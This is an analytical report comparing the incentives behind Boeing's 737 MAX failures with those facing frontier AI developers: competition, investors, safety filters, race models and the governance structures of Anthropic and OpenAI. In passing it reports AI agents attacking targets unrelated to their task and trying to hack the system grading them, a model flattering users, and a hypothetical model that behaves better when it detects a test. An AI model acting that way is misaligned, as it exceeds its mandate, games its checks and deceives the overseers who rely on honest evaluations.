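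Companies have less reason to remove filters as they get cheaper, and almost none would bother to remove one that accounted for 1 percent of serving costs. The danger is greater for safeguards that stay expensive, such as having a second model or a person review long tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own. A company could also keep a filter on but save money less visibly, by checking only a sample of conversations or using a smaller model to check them. Customers would notice only that the service had become faster.

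Amodei wrote that some other developers used similar filters but not all did, and he feared that companies would gradually drop them to undercut one another on cost.

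## How rivals and customers change the reward for safety

Amodei's worry about filters assumes that customers would accept a cheaper model without them. Boeing sold the MAX partly on a similar saving, because airlines spent less if their pilots needed no simulator training. A careful company can therefore lose customers to its rivals. It can also win them, but only if customers suffer from accidents and can tell which supplier is safer.

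### Two aircraft makers and several AI developers

An airline that wanted a large single-aisle jet in 2011 could buy from Boeing or Airbus. It would fly the aircraft for twenty years or more and employed pilots and engineers who could question the design. Such buyers have the skill to demand safety, and some tried. In 2017 Lion Air asked about simulator training for the MAX, but Boeing employees talked the airline out of it, according to internal messages that Boeing later gave to Congress. Southwest's contract with Boeing showed that it wanted to avoid such training.

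At least five companies develop frontier AI models, and they release new ones every few months. Many of their customers pay by use and can leave without notice. A programmer can test in an afternoon whether a new model writes better code, but not whether it would help someone attack a hospital's computers. Airlines could not see the main danger in the MAX either, because Boeing had not told them about MCAS.

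Aircraft accidents are much easier to trace than harms from AI. A crash kills paying passengers, and government investigators recover the flight recorders and publish the cause. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model and may never learn that one was involved. Victims who aren't customers have no purchase to cancel. Chakravorti argues that they also lack information, and proposes that AI developers publish a second prospectus on the risks to everyone other than investors.

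### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford University, presents a simple model of how rivalry affects caution. It was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

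The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The paper calls e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

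Suppose there are five teams, μ is 1, enmity (e) is 0.5, and nobody knows how capable any team is. All five begin with a safety level of 0.6. If one team cuts its level to 0.59, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 21 percent. Winning is worth 0.3 more to it than losing, because the AI works 60 percent of the time and enmity is 0.5, so the extra percentage point is worth 0.003. But the cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the 20 percent of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The team therefore gains by cutting, and each of its rivals would gain by doing the same.

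They stop at a level of 0.4, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In general, with n teams, they settle at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Five teams in this example have a 60 percent chance of disaster. With two teams, the formula gives exactly 1, and the risk disappears.

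The paper also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With the same values of μ and e, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because weak teams learn that they are weak. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety to make up for a low one. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 permits a safety level of only 0.2, since at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

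More rivals usually increase the risk. The one exception is that extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than caution. With μ at 6 instead of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model doesn't include growth pressure, but such pressure would plausibly raise e, because a company whose valuation assumes that it will lead the market has more to lose when a rival gets there first. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, raising e from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 percent. If growth pressure does raise e, investors could make AI more dangerous without asking anyone to cut a safety budget.

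AI developers also know a lot about one another. They can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, and Anthropic now has to publish its sales every quarter. AI developers are probably closest to the last column of the table.

The assumption that the winner takes everything fits the AI industry less well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell AI systems at the same time, and a company that falls behind in spring can catch up by autumn. A single release is therefore worth less than winning is in the theoretical model. The assumption would fit better if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a small lead kept growing.

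The model assumes that a developer suffers along with everyone else after a disaster, which fits only the worst cases. Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and a catastrophe of that size would hurt the developer too. After a smaller accident, the developer may lose little while outsiders lose a lot, which would give it less reason to be careful than the teams in the model have.

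### A market in which customers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) leaves out the race and examines who has a reason to pay for safety when businesses build products on someone else's model. It covers ordinary errors, such as bad advice or abusive language, but not catastrophes.

Tsoy analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. In the main version of the analysis, the provider bears none of this loss. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and competes for travelers.

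The provider has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and they will pay more for it. But it invests before it negotiates with them, and then receives only part of what they save. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone, so none pays for the benefit to the others.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription, captures half of what each agency gains, and needs four times as much safety data to help the agencies twice as much. If the agencies do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots end up equally safe but at a higher cost. If the agencies do no training, nobody makes up for a provider that spends too little, and the chatbots are less safe.

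Agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more trips, but it takes some of those sales from other agencies. It gains from these sales even though they don't increase the industry's total.

Suppose the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, two agencies would each aim for about 1.3 times the safety level that maximizes profit for an industry of two, and five agencies would each aim for about 1.9 times the level that does so for an industry of five. Each of the five would still aim about 20 percent lower than each of the two, because an agency with more competitors sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents.

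In Tsoy's analysis, adding model providers lowers fees but leaves the amount of safety about the same, whereas adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous. The results differ because safety work never delays a provider in Tsoy's analysis. A developer could face both situations at once, with business customers who want fewer embarrassing errors and a rival whose next model is due in three weeks. It would then have good reason to fix the errors its customers notice while rushing tests for dangers that customers don't notice.

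Like the travel agencies, Boeing's airline customers bore part of the cost of accidents, and they could have bought extra safety by paying for simulator training. But Tsoy's result depends on customers knowing what can go wrong, and the airlines did not know about the software that their pilots most needed to practice with.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic suggests in its IPO filing that its safety positioning may attract businesses, but also warns that its precautions could slow its gains in capability. Both effects can occur together, and the balance depends on how much extra business the positioning brings in. Anthropic's revenue figures don't show which customers came for safety and which came for better code.

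A survey offers some support for the more hopeful statement. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked 600 people who make technology decisions at US companies why they had changed AI models. Its report, *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, found that 46 percent cited security and safety, slightly more than cited price (44 percent) or performance (42 percent). But these businesses may have been thinking mainly of their own confidential data. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's struggles in the third quarter of 2026 partly to problems with how Claude Fable retains data, users' dislike of several other Claude models, and a strong rival from OpenAI, none of which concerns danger to outsiders.

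In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Claude then became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Anthropic therefore lost one very large customer because of its restrictions but apparently gained many small ones. However, the public can understand a dispute over how a customer may use a model far more easily than one over the length of a safety test.

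Sometimes customers prefer the less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The error was easy to fix, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

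Amodei argues that careful companies can still lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. He adds that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. In his account, researchers do more than customers to push companies toward safety. This is plausible because researchers understand the risks better and each of them is hard to replace.

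Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company's accounts don't include sales it chose not to make. He also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that a careful company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### What Boeing and AI developers lost after accidents

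Even if customers won't pay extra for safety, a company may fear how they and its investors would react to an accident. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at about $18.6 billion. Of this, $8.3 billion was compensation for airlines, $6.3 billion was higher production costs, and $4 billion was the expected cost of stopping and slowly restarting the factory. A year later, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, though $1.77 billion of that was also compensation for airlines.

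Boeing's shares fell 11 percent in the two trading days after the Ethiopian crash. By the end of 2019, they were 23 percent below their 8 March price, although the US stock market had risen. Shareholders had lost about $55 billion, roughly three times Boeing's estimate of the direct cost.

Boeing's customers were more forgiving, partly because Airbus's factories were full for years ahead and an airline that switched would have faced a long wait. In June 2019, with every MAX grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Boeing still ended the year with minus 87 net orders, after removing sales it no longer expected to complete, while Airbus had 768.

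The record so far does not show that incidents hurt AI developers more than they hurt Boeing, even though AI developers' customers can leave much faster.

| Incident | What followed |
|---|---|
| Google's Bard gives a wrong answer about a telescope in an advertisement, February 2023 | Alphabet's shares fall nearly 8 percent in a day, a loss of about $100 billion |
| Google's Gemini produces historically absurd images of people, February 2024 | Alphabet's shares fall about 4 percent on the first trading day after a weekend of criticism |
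| xAI's Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Within a week, the Pentagon announces a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million |
| Grok makes sexualized images of real people, around New Year 2026 | xAI announces $20 billion of new funding on 6 January |
| OpenAI's agents carry out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, 2026 | In September investors offer to value OpenAI 41 percent above its March price |

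Nobody was physically hurt in the incidents behind the two largest losses, but investors had reason to care because the incidents suggested that Google was falling behind. The Bard error probably did not cause the whole fall by itself, because Google also gave a disappointing presentation on the same day, one day after Microsoft had shown off a rival search engine.

The Grok scandal of January 2026 comes closer to testing whether investors punish harm to outsiders. Users of the social network X had discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI's customers requested the images, and the victims were mostly people outside that group. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's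 media regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature.

During the scandal, xAI announced a funding round $5 billion larger than its target. This is weaker evidence than it appears from the timing, because investors had been negotiating for weeks and had probably committed their money before the scandal broke. Still, the scandal did not stop the deal. In February SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what other investors thought.

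Investors had less damage to react to in OpenAI's case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Investors who agreed with him might have marked down every AI developer, but they might also have seen the incident as evidence of how capable the agents had become.

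These reactions affect how much a safety test is worth to shareholders. In the earlier example of a growth company, a two-week delay cost at most 1.5 percent of the company's value. If investors reacted to an accident as they did to Boeing's, cutting the share price 23 percent, a two-week test would pay for itself if it had more than about a 6.5 percent chance of preventing an accident. If an accident cost only 1 percent of the company's value, the test would not pay for itself even if it were certain to prevent the accident. The 1.5 percent figure is pessimistic, and under milder assumptions about the delay, a much smaller chance of preventing an accident would justify the test. But shareholders have little financial reason to want the test if they expect an accident to cost the company little.

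No AI accident has yet killed hundreds of identifiable people and led to an official finding that the product caused their deaths, as a plane crash can. If one did, investors might react severely, and customers could leave the developer within days. Boeing's shareholders reacted little to the first crash and turned against the company only after the second.

### Slowing down together

If each developer cuts safety because its rivals do, all of them could gain from an agreement to stop. In the race with five teams, each ends up with a safety level of 0.4 and an expected payoff of 0.24. If all five stayed at 0.9, each would still win one time in five, but the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 10 percent and every team's expected payoff would rise to 0.54. Any team that secretly dropped to 0.8 would have an even higher expected payoff, so someone would need to check that the teams keep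 to the agreement.

Several people inside the industry made this argument in September 2026. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at Anthropic, in posts that reached 100 million people. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." *Scoop* also reports that he gave up his shares in the company to leave, which makes him a more credible witness than someone with a stake in either outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's explanation, the race, is compatible with pressure from investors but does not depend on it.

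Amodei published his essay a few days later. He argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because of what OpenAI's agents had done. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

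Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Outside evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing things, but they do not in themselves delay a model. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone would have to sacrifice that advantage.

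Mowshowitz found the same limit in Anthropic's IPO filing, along with a more awkward passage. By his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei had written in his essay that developers should pursue this very carefully, "if at all". The two statements are consistent if Anthropic expects the race to continue but would prefer that it didn't. However, a company has little room to act on that preference once it has told investors that doing so means losing to its rivals.

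*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match the commitment to evaluators, which was the easy part of the plan. This is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top. Evaluators could also help with secret cheating. In the race model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes things worse, but the model gives teams no way to check each other's precautions, which is what evaluators would do.

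Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but objects to letting the competing companies set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing its IPO. A general slowdown tends to benefit whichever company is ahead, so a leading company's proposal for one deserves suspicion even when the company is sincere.

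Four consumers took a version of this objection to court. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They asked for triple damages and an order to stop. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements, contains no leaked emails and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

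The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, a developer takes a legal risk just by asking whether it may cooperate. The plaintiffs also represent customers' interests quite accurately, since someone who pays for an AI model each month gets a worse deal if the next one arrives late, and receives only a tiny share of any reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

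Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of such suits could deter even legal cooperation. Developers could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, report accidents to each other, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause would relieve schedule pressure the most, but it would also be the hardest to defend in court. Unlike a joint test, it limits what customers can buy, and courts applying antitrust law are particularly suspicious of limits on output.

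Boeing and Airbus could not have agreed to delay their new jets either, but they did not need an agreement to keep a minimum standard, because the FAA and its European counterpart could refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft from either company. In November Amodei proposed a similar check on AI companies, a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside every frontier developer and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei still asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job. A law would at least remove the excuse that rivals are not doing theirs. It would also solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another.

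## Who inside the company can delay a release

Without such a law, a delay for safety usually has to come from someone inside the company. At Boeing this meant the managers of the MAX program or, above them, a board elected by ordinary shareholders. Shareholders have much less say over the boards of most AI developers, and some of those boards also have a different legal duty.

Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI are all Delaware companies. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of a traditional corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Gadinis (2026) contrasts this with the court's rule for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations.

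Boeing's directors were less constrained than the ruling suggests. They could lawfully have delayed the MAX, because a fatal flaw threatened shareholders too. In 2021 the same court let shareholders sue them for neglecting safety, noting that the board had no committee responsible for safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. A duty to the public makes the most difference when an accident would do great harm to outsiders but little to shareholders, as with several AI incidents so far.

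### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets its directors put that purpose ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. Courts accept almost any balance between the two that informed directors choose, provided they have no personal interest in the decision, and only shareholders can sue over it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

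A bigger difference between Anthropic and Boeing is who chooses the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five people with no financial interest in the company, and it generally elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who could weigh profit against the public interest when a decision had consequences far beyond the company. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of shares that create this arrangement.

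| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | The founders jointly, through one share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, through one share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
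| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share. If they can't agree, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors still could not replace the whole board at once.

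The trust has less power over products than its board majority suggests. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported days before Anthropic's IPO filing that the trust could block major decisions, on terms the company had not disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence a release mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

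The trustees may also struggle to judge a technical warning. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health organization, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

An empty board seat can give the chief executive the final say on a release. In early October, loops (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board with three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. The chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter if the two groups had disagreed about a release that week.

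An outside investor who thinks the trustees are breaking the trust's rules will find it hard to sue them. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The calculation leaves out the trustees' shares and the founders' special share. Ten percent of the whole company was worth about $150 billion at the IPO price, but the required stake is worth somewhat less because Class N shares have no votes. Nobody who first bought shares in the IPO can qualify before November 2027.

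The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, relays the view that this right matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. It would not let a large investor overturn a decision the trustees were entitled to make.

Stockholders have a separate power to overrule the trust. In 2023 the trust's legal designers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders couldn't assess the failsafe without knowing how large the majority had to be, and that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to help reach it. The concern about Amazon and Google is weaker now because Class N shares, which are held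 mainly by such partners, carry no votes.

Mowshowitz found in the October filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the people best placed to defeat the trustees are those the trustees are meant to check. Employees might refuse to overrule the trust, since many joined Anthropic for its caution. But the group of employees who can vote changes as people leave. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose their special voting shares if they go to work for a competitor.

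None of these bodies normally decides whether to release a model. Sharma explains that a team at Anthropic first tests whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The company needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems pose much of the same risk. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight.

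### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release directly, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

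OpenAI made similar commitments to Delaware's attorney general, including that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That is a stricter duty than Anthropic's directors have, since they must always weigh shareholders' money against other interests. OpenAI must also answer to two state officials, whereas Sharma lists only insiders and very large shareholders as able to enforce Anthropic's trust.

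The weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In that position, the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Delaware required the foundation to add at least one more director with no seat on the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

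The foundation also has a financial interest. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, though sales of new shares have probably diluted the foundation's stake. A 10 percent fall in the valuation would cost the foundation roughly $30 billion, more than the $25 billion it has promised to health research and protection against AI risks. Its directors could convince themselves that a higher valuation serves the mission.

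OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated substitute, first decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but it cannot block a release. If the foundation's committee disagrees with the decision, it has to intervene.

### Whether control frees managers from investors

Founders also control SpaceX and Meta. Musk leads SpaceX, and its listing concentrated power in his hands. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Neither company has a trust or foundation above its board.

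In theory, all four companies can disappoint investors more safely than Boeing could. As Gadinis describes the argument for Anthropic, directors elected by a trust could put the public first and wait out a fall in the share price. He told ABC News that Twitter's directors, by contrast, had little choice but to accept Musk's offer for the company because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

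In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks. Its founders later wrote that they had been "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, adds that the company chose not to build image and video generators, though it wanted the compute for research as well as safety. These cases are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes wait, but little evidence of whether anyone could make them wait, because the leaders agreed with the decisions.

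Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the IPO price. That is about 200 times what Boeing paid Muilenburg in the four years to 2018. If a lost quarter reduced the company's value by 10 percent, as in the costliest version of the earlier example, each founder would lose $2 billion on paper.

The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so only about $400 million of that loss would fall on the part they plan to keep. The rest would fall on the causes they support, which also gives them a reason to care about the price. They would lose little control by keeping the pledge. According to Lichtenberg, a founder who gives away 98 percent of their shares still has a say over the special share, though one who sells too many can lose it. Control over the board lets the founders ignore other shareholders, but they still have a reason to protect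 the value of their own shares.

Staff can apply pressure without any votes. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no legal power to reverse this. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

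The evidence is mixed on whether this episode shows safety losing to profit, as people often claim. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part in the dismissal, while Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The board also removed a popular leader with almost no explanation. Employees would have much less reason to walk out over one delayed model, especially if the directors explained the danger. The episode does establish that people who can leave together can defeat a board with full legal authority within a week.

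Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, think guardians of a company's mission can end up harming it. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, could not easily remove its independent directors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value in the following months, and in 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job.

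Two cases are too few to establish a rule. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including Anthropic. In June, Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because he understood that investors could dissolve the trust if it went too far, which would make the trustees more careful. Safety advocates dislike that power for the same reason. A trustee who expects to lose a confrontation will avoid one, and would give up the delays that cost the most money first.

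Founder control can also protect managers from investors who want more caution. Zuckerberg's votes insulated Meta from investors, but the company did not use that freedom to be careful. It spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

### A request for 90 days

Suppose a safety team finds, two weeks before a release, that a model behaves better when it detects a test than when it doesn't. The team asks for 90 days to find out why. The sales department objects that it has promised customers the model and that a rival will release a similar one within a month. The company has enough cash to wait, but waiting would slow its growth.

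At Anthropic, a request to delay a release goes to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they approve it, the delay begins, and no investor can vote to stop it. The sales department might warn them that a delay could put funding at risk as well as customers, since Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Those targets are redacted in the public documents.

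If Amodei sides with the sales department, the approval he needs depends on his argument for release. If he relies heavily on the claim that the rival's model will create the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, which gives the trustees a direct veto. If he argues that the existing tests are good enough, the policy does not require either body's approval. A chief executive who wants a quick release therefore has a reason to argue that the model is safe, rather than admit a danger and point to the competition.

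The Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse to agree to a release. Sharma asks how the company would settle disagreements among management, the board and the trust, and whether it would still follow that process when a delay was expensive. The officer could also alert the board's safety and risk committee. In October, its two members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. The board can still take them up because it has general authority over management. With every seat filled, the four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and order Amodei to delay the release.

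If those four directors declined to act, the trustees could replace them, but the model would probably be on sale before the trustees could find new directors and explain the problem to them, since they would have only two weeks. If the directors did impose the delay, the founders would need the employees' support to overrule the trust. That seems unlikely over one 90-day delay, but more likely if the trust's directors kept ordering delays while rivals pulled ahead.

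At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend a delay, and Altman could reject it. The foundation's committee could then halt the release without proving that the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. Under the rules, this is a stronger check than any at Anthropic, because the committee can act on a single model within days and doesn't need a majority of the company's board.

Altman and the investors would have to respond in other ways. They could press the foundation's other directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, to change the committee's members. Investors who had not yet paid into the current funding round could withhold their money. Fried expects that if the structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Any of these would take longer than ordering a delay, so the committee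 would probably win the first dispute, but its members would know that they might lose their powers after a second or third.

Both companies' rules also depend on the warning reaching someone who can act on it. In the imagined case, the team noticed the problem and wrote it down. Gadinis thinks Anthropic is weakest at noticing problems. It has told investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Boeing employees noticed that MCAS might depend on a single sensor, but the concern went no further than their colleagues.

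At SpaceX or Meta, the safety team would have to persuade Musk or Zuckerberg, or a manager who reports to one of them. If that failed, the team could appeal to the directors, but the founder can replace them.

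## What aircraft certification does and what AI developers face instead

When everyone in charge of a company wants to go ahead with a product, only an outsider can stop it. The FAA has that power over American aircraft makers, but no agency has it over AI developers, although by December 2026 several governments could demand information from them, fine them or press them to withdraw a model.

### The four functions of aircraft certification

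The FAA is best known for approving aircraft designs before they carry passengers. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it more than five years later. Because the MAX was a version of the older 737, the FAA amended the existing type certificate and mostly examined the parts that had changed. The agency also approves the factory's quality system and certifies each finished airplane. Manufacturers need the FAA's permission even to test-fly a new design.

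The second function of certification is to make the manufacturer show that its aircraft meets published standards. The standards for aircraft systems limit how often a failure may happen, depending on how bad its effects would be.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Major: extra work for the crew, possibly injuries | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About once in 10 million flight hours |
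| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

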